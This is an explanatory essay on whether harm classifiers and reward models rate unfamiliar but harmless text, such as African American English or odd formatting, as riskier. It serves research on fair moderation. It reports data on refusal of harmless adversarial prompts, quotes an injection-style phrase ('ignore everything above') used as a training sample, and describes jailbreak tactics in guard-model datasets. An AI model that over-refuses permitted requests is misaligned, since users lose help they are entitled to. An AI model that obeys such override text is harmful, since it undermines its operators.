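# Does safety training mistake unfamiliar content for dangerous content?

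## What would it mean for a risk score to depend on unfamiliarity?

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Companies use harm classifiers to screen social media posts, prompts to chatbots and image generators, and chatbots' answers. A related kind of model, the reward model, scores a chatbot's answers during training and so shapes how the chatbot behaves afterwards. Both learn from a limited sample of text and then score a lot of text that looks nothing like the sample. The evidence so far is mixed on whether they rate harmless text as riskier when it is unfamiliar.

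In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with a harmless image-generator prompt in Standard American English (SAE) for a black-and-white photograph of a bedroom with an unmade bed and an open laptop "resting on rumpled sheets". NSFW-T, an open-source filter for "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, gave the prompt a risk score of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite the prompt in African American English (AAE), with the laptop "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets", and the score rose to 0.69. The filter counts anything above 0.5 as toxic, so it would pass the first prompt and block the second, although both describe the same room.

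The filter may have been trained on very little AAE, and its score may reflect how unfamiliar the text was. This pair of prompts can't establish that, because the second is more informal than the first as well as perhaps rarer, and either difference could have changed the score.

### How a harm classifier gets its scores

A developer usually begins with a pretrained language model, which has already picked up the general patterns of text from a very large body of writing. The developer then continues its training on a much smaller set of texts with labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For each text $x$ the model produces a raw number $f(x)$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes that number into a risk score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

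$$-[\,y \log s(x) + (1-y)\log(1-s(x))\,]$$

where $y$ is the label. A harmless text with a score of 0.07 contributes a loss of about 0.07, and one with a score of 0.69 contributes 1.17, so training pushes hard against confident mistakes. It does so only for texts in the training set, though. Nothing in the loss directly fixes the score of a text unlike any of them.

The meaning of the labels matters as much as their number. Li's *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* describes training NSFW-T on 14,317 Reddit posts and defines the target as text that people consider inappropriate and unprofessional, which is not quite the same as harmful text. "Sittin' on them wrinkled sheets" is arguably less "professional" than the original wording, so the filter's score of 0.69 may be partly due to this definition.

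Newer systems are much larger. A guard model is a harm classifier, usually built from a language model, that screens the prompts or answers of another model. Qwen (2025), the team behind the Chinese language models of that name, trained its Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million samples, some labeled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models. The main version outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe rather than a number. When the team doubled the share of safe examples relative to an even split, the model became more permissive and moved some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe.

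To turn a score into a decision, someone picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A lower threshold raises both, which is why neither rate means much without the other. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two influences with a pair of measures from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise:

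$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})]$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the center of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, $d'$, measures how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text, whatever its threshold. A lower criterion, $c$, means that the classifier flags everything more readily.

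A classifier with a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16% has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. If the rates rise to 93% and 31%, $d'$ is still about 2, and only the criterion has shifted, to −0.5. The classifier catches more harmful content but is no better at telling it from harmless content. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted refusals by 13 chat models as flags and found that the instructions in a system prompt mostly shifted the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under instructions that stressed refusing than under ones that stressed answering, while changes in $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

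Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are harmful. If a tenth of the texts in a collection are harmful, a classifier that gives every text a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling harmful texts from harmless ones. The standard summary of calibration, expected calibration error, averages the gaps between scores and actual frequencies. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that this measure mixes discrimination with a general tendency towards confidence or caution.

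A well-calibrated classifier can still give a harmless text a higher risk score because its dialect is unfamiliar. Suppose 30% of the texts in an unfamiliar dialect are harmful and the classifier can't tell which. It would then give every text in that dialect a score of 0.3, including the harmless ones, while an equally harmless text in a familiar dialect might get 0.02.

### How a reward model gets its scores

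For a reward model, people compare answers instead of labelling texts one by one. A developer shows an annotator two answers to the same prompt and records which one the annotator prefers. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward $r$. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences: the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. The loss for one comparison is

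$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2 points, 0.69 if the two answers tie, and 2.13 if the chosen answer is behind by 2 points.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train a language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A reward model that gives lower scores to unfamiliar wording would therefore teach the language model to avoid it, even if no annotator thought the wording harmful.

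However, an answer can get a low reward for being wrong, curt or beside the point, as well as for being dangerous. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that preference data often mix helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and that the reward stands for something like how preferable an answer is overall. A low reward therefore shouldn't be read as a rating of danger. They asked reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One model gave "pathologist", a poor but harmless answer, a score of −9.25, about the same as the −9.31 it gave "killers".

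The scale has no natural zero, either. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the loss. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. Both answers in a training pair share a prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the loss the same. In practice, a reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its scores for different prompts are probably not arbitrary, but this training never compares them with each other. The fair comparison is therefore between a familiar and an unfamiliar wording of the same answer to the same prompt.

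### Unfamiliar to what?

A text is always unfamiliar relative to some particular body of data or experience, and at least three such bodies matter for a harm classifier.

One is the pretraining data. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for AAE in 12 collections of text that developers use for pretraining, and found it in as little as 0.007% of documents. The true share may be even lower. They used an automatic classifier to find the documents, and when AAE speakers read samples of what it found in one collection, fewer than half had identifiable features of the dialect. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 of the filters that developers use to clean such collections, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE. A model pretrained on this material may therefore represent AAE poorly before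 any safety training begins.

A language model may have read plenty of Swahili or legal Latin and still have had no labelled safety examples of either. Qwen lists 119 supported languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, but 13 languages account for about 94% of its training samples. A Reddit post is unlikely to contain camera settings such as "35mm lens, f/2.0", so both versions of the bedroom prompt were probably unlike the safety data for the NSFW-T filter. The version that scored 0.07 was very likely unfamiliar too, and it is not obvious that the AAE version was the more unfamiliar of the two.

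Unfamiliarity may also affect the people who supply the labels. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half the ratings from members of the group in question and half from outsiders. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. In most of these disagreements, outsiders rated as toxic what insiders considered benign, but for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm. Group membership is only a rough stand-in for familiarity. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) warns that members of a group also differ among themselves about what is hateful, and cites an earlier finding by Waseem that amateur annotators label more text as hate speech than experts do.

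Unlike the other two, an annotator's unfamiliarity affects the labels. A classifier that reproduces those labels will overrate the risk of a dialect the annotator doesn't know, however many examples of it the training set contains, and more data labeled the same way would make the classifier more confident in the error.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that, among texts of equal actual harm, the expected risk score rises with unfamiliarity. Let $s(x)$ be the risk score of a text $x$, $h(x)$ its actual harm, and $u(x)$ its unfamiliarity relative to some named body of data. Under the hypothesis, $E[s(x) \mid h(x)=h,\ u(x)=u]$ increases with $u$ for both harmful and harmless texts. For reward models, the corresponding hypothesis is that, among equally good answers to the same prompt, the expected reward falls as unfamiliarity rises.

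The condition of equal harm is necessary because unfamiliar text may really be harmful more often, for instance because attackers disguise their requests in odd ways. In that case, a higher average score for unfamiliar text would not be an error. Harm also has to be measured independently of the labels under suspicion.

Some detectors treat unfamiliar content as dangerous by design. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes one that scores how typical an input is of safe behaviour, without using a list of harms, and acknowledges that it can flag legitimate inputs that differ from the safe training set. Ordinary harm classifiers have no such rule built in, so if they also treat unfamiliar content as dangerous, they learned to do so in training.

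Scores on unfamiliar text may instead just be noisier, with errors in both directions. There is some reason to expect noise. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data give different rewards to identical answers, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among reward models as a sign that an answer is out of distribution (unlike the training data). Such disagreement shows that the scores are unreliable, but not whether they are too high, too low or right on average.

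Noise can still look exactly like a bias against the unfamiliar. In an invented example, the raw scores of familiar harmless texts follow a bell curve centred on −2, and those of familiar harmful texts follow one centred on +2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Unfamiliarity could then either add 1 to every raw score, as the hypothesis predicts, or double the standard deviation without changing the averages.

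| | Harmless texts flagged (FPR) | Harmful texts flagged (TPR) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text | 2.3% | 97.7% | 4 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, scores shifted up by 1 | 15.9% | 99.9% | 4 | −1 |
| Unfamiliar, scores twice as noisy | 15.9% | 84.1% | 2 | 0 |

The false positive rate is the same in the last two rows, so anyone who tested only harmless text would see flags rise sevenfold without knowing whether the hypothesis or noise explained it. Harmful texts distinguish the two, because the classifier catches slightly more of them under the hypothesis but misses many more under noise. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) encountered a related problem when they tested five open systems in eleven languages. If one reports only false positives, the language a system reads worst can look like the one it treats most fairly.

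Averaging the risk scores instead of counting flags doesn't solve this problem, because the scores cannot go below 0 or above 1. A harmless text with a raw score of −4 has a risk score of 0.02. If noise moves the raw score up or down by 3 with equal probability, the average risk score rises to 0.13, because the risk score can rise much further from 0.02 than it can fall. For a harmful text at +4, the same noise lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.87. So noise alone can produce the effect the hypothesis predicts for clearly harmless text, and the opposite effect for clearly harmful text.

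The other rival explanation is that a classifier responds to particular features it has learned to associate with harm, such as a slur, a dialect spelling or a casual tone. Such a feature raises the scores of both harmful and harmless text, so the harmless text scores too high. Harmful text with none of the learned features is missed. Other unfamiliar text, such as a recipe in Finnish, need not score high, and a feature that happened to go with harmless labels in training would lower scores. Kim and colleagues interpret their results this way, since typos that displaced the prompts equally far in a text encoder did not raise scores as the dialect did. Sabadin and colleagues defend a broad version of this view, arguing that over-flagging and missed harm both come from judging a message by its surface form instead of by what it does.

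To learn that a feature goes with harm, a classifier needs examples of that feature or something close to it, so the feature has to be at least somewhat familiar. In this respect, learning such an association is nearly the reverse of mistaking unfamiliar content for dangerous content.

The two accounts are sometimes hard to distinguish. Sabadin and colleagues cite results from HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Four detectors handled harmless profanity almost perfectly but labeled most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs hateful, with accuracies between roughly 18% and 40%. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but very few slurs used in solidarity. If so, the detectors scored these sentences by the familiar slur because they had rarely been trained on its harmless use. Qwen's developers try to prevent this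 sort of error by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the model does not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger. This method only covers the forms that someone thought to pair.

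## Why might a trained model treat unfamiliar input as harmful?

The training loss doesn't directly fix the score a model gives to text unlike its training data, but that score may still be predictable. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs of many neural networks drift towards a particular value as their inputs become less like the training data. They call this value the optimal constant solution, which is the prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. It becomes the network's default prediction when an input provides little usable information.

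If harm classifiers revert in this way, their scores for unfamiliar text depend on how much of their training data was harmful. A classifier trained mostly on harmful texts would flag very unfamiliar text whatever it contained.

### Why the output drifts towards the base rate

For a harm classifier, the optimal constant solution is easy to find. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training texts is harmful and that the classifier has to give every text the same score $s$. Its average loss is then

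$$-[\,p \log s + (1-p)\log(1-s)\,]$$

which is lowest at $s = p$. So the best score without the input is the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the training data.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network processes unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's internal representation by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called bias terms. Training aligns the weights with the fairly small number of directions that the representations of training inputs occupy. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so the multiplication produces a smaller result, and later layers shrink it further. The bias terms are the same for every input, so they determine more of the output as the signal from the input weakens.

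Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. When they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal shrank in the later layers. They also calculated that if the signal near the end were exactly zero, the networks' output would be close to the optimal constant solution.

It is less obvious why the bias terms should add up to the base rate. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with a single bias term at the end, the bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. So the default matches the base rate only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Safety data may not, because developers often add borderline harmless texts on purpose. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports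 that in the corpus used to build the team's earlier guard model, 35.0% of the records are harmful and 47.9% are harmless but close to the boundary of some policy. An excess of harmless texts near the boundary would push the default below the base rate.

### What the base rate does to flags

A classifier might compute a raw score $f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x) + b$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the final representation of the text, $w$ the weights and $b$ the bias. If $\varphi(x)$ shrinks to zero, the risk score $\sigma(f(x))$ becomes $\sigma(b)$. This equals the base rate $p$ of harmful examples in the training data when $b = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 if 60% of the examples are harmful and −2.20 if 10% are.

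Let the signal $w\cdot\varphi(x)$ be −3 for a harmless text and +3 for a harmful one when both use familiar wording. The table shows the risk scores as unfamiliar wording weakens both signals.

| Signal remaining | Harmless text, 60% classifier | Harmful text, 60% classifier | Harmless text, 10% classifier | Harmful text, 10% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
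| 50% | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers get both texts right in familiar wording. In very unfamiliar wording, the 60% classifier flags everything and the 10% classifier flags nothing. But the 60% classifier doesn't flag the harmless text until about 86% of the signal is gone, whereas the 10% classifier misses the harmful text once only 27% is gone.

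In both classifiers, the harmless text's score rises and the harmful text's score falls. Reversion would therefore produce only half of the hypothesised effect, since under the hypothesis unfamiliarity raises the scores of harmful texts too. Reversion also can't raise a harmless text that starts below the default any higher than the default. The bedroom prompt in AAE scored 0.69 on the NSFW-T filter, and reversion alone could explain this only if that filter's default were at least 0.69. Kim and colleagues' typos did not raise that filter's scores as the dialect did, which is also evidence against a general drift.

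Both base rates in the example are realistic. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for Chinese, lists one data source that is 16% unsafe and another that is 56.5% unsafe. ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, is 7% harmful by the counts in *SafeRoute* (2025). The base rate depends largely on which sources a developer picks and how they are balanced, and it may have little to do with how common harm is in the texts the classifier later scores.

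### Evidence from images and text

Kang and colleagues tested for reversion on eight datasets, seven of them made up of images, including everyday objects, animals, faces and skin lesions. They measured how unfamiliar each set of test inputs was by training a small separate model to tell it from the training inputs, then scoring the set from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable). The main network's predictions were generally closer to the optimal constant solution when the score was higher. This trend held for three loss functions. One had the network predict its own margin of error, and the predicted margin grew as the inputs became less familiar, which rules out the simpler explanation that every output shrinks towards zero.

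The eighth dataset consisted of Amazon reviews, classified by DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model closely related to the one underlying NSFW-T. The unfamiliar reviews came from different customers, and to widen the gap the researchers kept only the ones that the classifier got wrong. This choice makes the result weak evidence that text classifiers revert to the base rate. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and less confident predictions usually lie closer to the base rate, so the predictions for these reviews might have looked like reversion even if the reviews had been familiar.

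Reversion also failed in two of the image experiments. In one, Kang and colleagues made small changes to handwritten digits to fool the classifier. The altered digits were easy to distinguish from the training data, but they produced larger internal representations than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the default. In the other, a network that estimated people's ages reverted when the researchers blurred the photographs, but not when they added speckled noise. Its age estimates rose as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

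The age estimates are a good analogy for the rival explanation that a classifier responds to learned features. An input can be unlike the training data as a whole and still contain one feature that produces a strong signal. If dialect spelling is such a feature for a harm classifier, the classifier's output for a text in that dialect will move away from the default.

Other research describes networks whose outputs become extreme instead. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025), the outputs of standard networks "explode" on toy problems when inputs are far from the training data, while a single normalization layer, which rescales the internal representation, keeps them within bounds. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) also claims that outputs diverge, but only for networks without normalization whose outputs have no upper or lower limit. It acknowledges that the outputs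 of networks with high-dimensional inputs often revert to a constant.

Language models contain many normalization layers, so the output of a harm classifier built from one probably doesn't grow without limit. It can still be extreme, such as a score of 0.99. Normalization also complicates the shrinking mechanism because it keeps the overall size of a representation roughly constant, though the part that lines up with the weights can still shrink. Kang and colleagues found similar trends with and without normalization in networks trained on digits and photographs, but they did not repeat this comparison for language models.

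### A default learned from unfamiliar examples

In a classifier built from a pretrained language model, the default may depend on a smaller part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model by continuing its training on a narrower task. Some of the fine-tuning examples will involve facts that the model did not learn in pretraining, which makes it hard to learn the right answer to each one. The model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer unfamiliar examples tend to have. Kang and colleagues propose that it then gives the same sort of answer to unfamiliar questions at test time.

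They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by testing the model on it before fine-tuning. For MMLU, they recorded how little probability the model gave to the right answer, and for TriviaQA, how many of its 12 attempts were wrong.

In one version of the MMLU training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were all B or C. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, and the second split it between B and C.

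The TriviaQA experiment separated the effect of unfamiliar examples' labels from the effect of the overall mix of labels. One model learned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. Another model's training data had just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions. Only the first model gave this answer more often as the test questions became less familiar, so the difference must have come from which training questions had that answer.

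In the experiment closest to a harm classifier, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 if an answer to a question was correct and 0 if it was false, instead of training them on comparisons between answers. They made false answers for MMLU by picking a wrong letter at random, and for TriviaQA by collecting wrong answers from Llama 2 7B and GPT-2. In every case, half of the familiar training examples had correct answers. The unfamiliar training examples all had correct answers for one model and false answers for the other. As the test examples became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether the answers were correct or false. Kang and colleagues then used this result to train "conservative" reward models, which tend to give unfamiliar answers low rewards.

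If the labels had been "harmful" and "harmless" instead of "correct" and "false", the first model would have rated unfamiliar harmless texts as dangerous. In effect, unfamiliarity itself would have become a feature that the model associates with harm. One can add it to the earlier formula as a separate term:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x) + b + v\,u(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is 1 for an unfamiliar text and 0 for a familiar one. The weight $v$ is positive if the unfamiliar training texts were harmful more often than the familiar ones, and negative if less often. By itself, a positive $v$ raises the risk scores of both harmful and harmless unfamiliar texts. The hypothesis requires this increase for both, and reversion to the overall base rate does not produce it.

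This result may not carry over to safety training. Kang and colleagues used "unfamiliar" for questions about facts the model lacked, written in the same style as its other training questions. They did not study unfamiliar styles, so a model may respond differently to a dialect or an odd format. They also trained their reward models on extreme data, in which every unfamiliar example had the same label.

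There also seems to be no direct replication on a larger or newer model, although Llama 2 7B is more than three years old. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers some indirect support. A model trained on synthetic biographies made up facts about people who were not in its training data, but it was less confident in those than in the facts it had learned about people in the data. Its outputs therefore reflected how familiar a person was, but this does not establish which default a larger guard model would learn.

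### The labels of unusual texts in safety data

Whether a harm classifier learns to treat unfamiliarity as a sign of harm probably depends on how its unfamiliar training texts are labelled. Developers don't normally publish how unfamiliar each text was, but some mark prompts as adversarial if they use role play, invented rules or similar devices to get round a chatbot's safety training. This label is an imperfect proxy for unfamiliarity because pretraining data probably includes plenty of role play.

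In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built the dataset WildGuardMix to train a guard model, also called WildGuard. They collected tactics from real users' attempts to get around safety training and applied them to harmful and harmless requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how the same rewriting method produced WildJailbreak, a dataset for training chat models. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) also reports separate counts for adversarial and other texts.

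| Training data | Plain prompts that are harmful | Adversarial prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, synthetic prompts | 73% (16,513 of 22,530) | 50% (15,778 of 31,528) |
| WildJailbreak | 50% (50,050 of 100,100) | 51% (82,728 of 161,434) |
| AprielGuard, standalone prompts | 35% (40,244 of 114,950) | 86% (45,071 of 52,665) |

If adversarial style were the only kind of unfamiliarity, and a model learned nothing else from these data, the weight $v$ would be about −1.0 for WildGuardMix, close to 0 for WildJailbreak and +2.4 for AprielGuard. The same mechanism would therefore make a guard model trained on WildGuardMix more lenient towards unusual prompts and AprielGuard much more suspicious of them. AprielGuard has some protection against this because it gives a separate verdict on whether a prompt is adversarial, and its data include harmless adversarial prompts, such as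 an instruction to ignore everything above and reply with "Hello".

*WildTeaming at Scale* also tested what happens without such harmless examples, by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions that contained no refusals, together with different parts of WildJailbreak as safety data. With no safety data, the model refused 0.8% of harmless adversarial prompts. It refused 54.8% when the safety data consisted only of harmful adversarial prompts, and 2.8% when harmless adversarial prompts were added. The model whose safety data was all harmful adversarial prompts refused 7.2% of plain harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, compared with 8.4% for the model with no safety data, so it had not become more cautious in general.

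In another run, the safety data contained only plain harmful prompts, so the adversarial style was unfamiliar relative to that data. The model refused only 2.0% of harmless adversarial prompts and gave harmful answers to 58.2% of harmful ones. If unfamiliarity were enough to make a model cautious, it should have refused many more of the harmless prompts. Refusals are not risk scores, but the result fits the idea of a learned default, since answering was by far the most common response in the training data. Seeing the adversarial style only with harmful requests did make the model suspicious of unusual prompts.

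A model could also learn to associate misspellings with harm. *AprielGuard* describes adding typos, digits in place of letters and paraphrases to the training data to make the model more robust, and one of its captions mentions typos and paraphrases specifically for unsafe content. If safe content received less of this noise, misspellings would be correlated with harm in the training data. A model could learn a similar association for dialects, where the labels also depend on how annotators react to the dialect.

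Some developers have found such associations and tried to correct them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes ordinary prompts that its guard model flags because of an aggressive tone, unusual formatting or an innocent use of an alarming word. Its remedy is to add harmless prompts about everyday, educational, professional and creative topics. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard model for Russian and English, matches each harmful example with a harmless one on a related subject where possible, much as Qwen pairs prompts of the same form.

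Harmless examples can also shift a model's default too far towards "safe". Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard model had begun to classify whole topics as safe. They then paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt. In an early version, different language models wrote the two answers, and the guard model's accuracy on such pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%. Yet its average score on six public benchmarks improved by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attributed this partly to the two language models' writing styles, which had revealed the labels. Even paired data can therefore teach a classifier to treat a particular writing style as dangerous.

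### Why comparisons fix no default reward

Most reward models for RLHF learn from comparisons, and for them the argument about defaults comes out differently. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same reward $r$. Its Bradley–Terry loss on each comparison is

$$-\log\sigma(r-r) = -\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

whether $r$ is −50 or 50. A harm classifier has no such freedom. If 10% of its training texts are harmful, a constant score of 0.1 gives an average loss of 0.33 and a constant score of 0.6 gives 0.88, so training favours 0.1. For a reward model, every constant is equally good, and there is no single optimal constant solution to revert to.

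Training on comparisons never adjusts the reward model's final bias term, because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. An unfamiliar answer with a very weak signal would get a reward near that bias, but the loss does not determine whether this is high or low compared with the rewards of familiar answers. For example, two reward models could both have a bias of 0. One gives familiar answers rewards between −5 and 5, and the other gives each of them 10 points more because of a feature they all share. Both models have the same training loss, and both might give 0 to an unfamiliar answer without that feature. That reward is in the middle of the first model's range for familiar answers but below the second model's entire range. A developer could remove the ambiguity by adding a penalty that keeps the average reward near zero.

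Comparisons can, however, teach a reward model to prefer familiar answers when the two answers in a pair differ in familiarity. Suppose the familiar answer wins a share $q$ of these mixed pairs and the model can't tell from anything else which answer is better. The loss is lowest when the familiar answer's reward is higher by

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The gap is 1.4 points if familiar answers win 80% of the time, and zero if they win half the time. If they win only 30% of the time, the unfamiliar answers lead by 0.8 points. A pair of equally unfamiliar answers, such as two in the same rare dialect, doesn't affect the gap.

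## How can a test separate unfamiliarity from danger?

A classifier can give a harmless text a higher risk score because it reverts to a default, has learned to suspect unusual text, or reacts to one particular feature. The simplest test would be to score many texts for both risk and unfamiliarity and see whether the two rise together. However, they could rise together even if the classifier made no errors, because texts from an unfamiliar source usually differ in content too.

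Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied how language models judge speakers of African American English (AAE) in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. For part of the study, they sampled tweets in AAE and Standardized American English (SAE) separately, so the two sets could differ in content as well as dialect. In examples from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the writer of an SAE tweet swears about traffic and the writer of an AAE tweet complains about a cold house. A toxicity classifier would probably give the SAE tweet a higher score because of the swearing, so the difference in scores wouldn't show how the classifier treats either dialect.

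### Measuring unfamiliarity

A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. According to the preprint, the smallest version of GPT-2 had an average perplexity of 460 on AAE tweets and 141 on SAE tweets. Those figures reflect GPT-2's pretraining data. Measuring unfamiliarity relative to a harm classifier's safety data would first require fine-tuning a language model on that data.

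*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on familiar texts, then tested how well the model's perplexity picks out unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random unfamiliar text gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the results for a simple word-counting classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar texts.

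| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 97.9% | 100% |
| News in five categories | News in 36 other categories | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Sentence pairs with a misspelled word | 43.9% | 98.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times | 19.6% | 100% |

Perplexity worked well for detecting a change of style or source, but much less well for detecting new topics in the same style. It did not detect the misspellings. It failed completely on repeated text, which scored as familiar because a language model can easily predict a repeated phrase.

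Mahalanobis distance is based on a classifier's internal representation of a text, $\varphi(x)$:

$$M(x)^2 = \min_k\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average representation of the training texts with label $k$ (harmful or harmless), and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the representations vary around those averages in each direction. A displacement of 3 is six standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.5, but only one where it is 3.

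This distance misses any difference that the classifier never learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. In larger image models, directions irrelevant to the change being tested also made the distance less effective at detecting unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUC by over 10 percentage points on average, but those directions differed between unfamiliar datasets.

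Measuring distance in a harm classifier's own representation creates a further problem, because that representation also determines the risk score. A text with an extremely strong harm signal may lie far from both averages for that reason alone, so distance and risk could rise together even among texts with familiar wording. Computing the distance with a separate model avoids this. The classifier's confidence, another common measure of unfamiliarity, is unsuitable here because it is calculated directly from the risk score.

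The third measure comes from a classifier $g$ trained to tell test texts from training texts. If it sees equal numbers of each, its ideal output is

$$g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)+p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so a score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as likely to occur in the test data as in the training data. Averaging $g$ over the test texts gives the score from 0.5 to 1 that Kang and colleagues used for whole datasets. As the table shows, such a classifier can detect changes that perplexity misses. But it measures how easy two sets are to tell apart, not how different they are, so one added phrase can score as high as a different language.

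It also uses any detectable difference between the training and test texts. If a tenth of the training texts and half of the test texts are harmful, harmful content becomes a sign that a text came from the test set, so $g$ partly measures harm. Including the same share of harmful texts in both sets prevents this.

### Pairs and controls

A better test compares harmless and harmful texts in familiar wording with two rewordings of each. One puts the same meaning in the wording of interest, such as a dialect. The other is a control that is equally unusual but lacks the dialect's features. If both rewordings raise the risk score by the same amount, unfamiliarity is a plausible cause. If only the dialect version raises it, the classifier is probably responding to something about the dialect.

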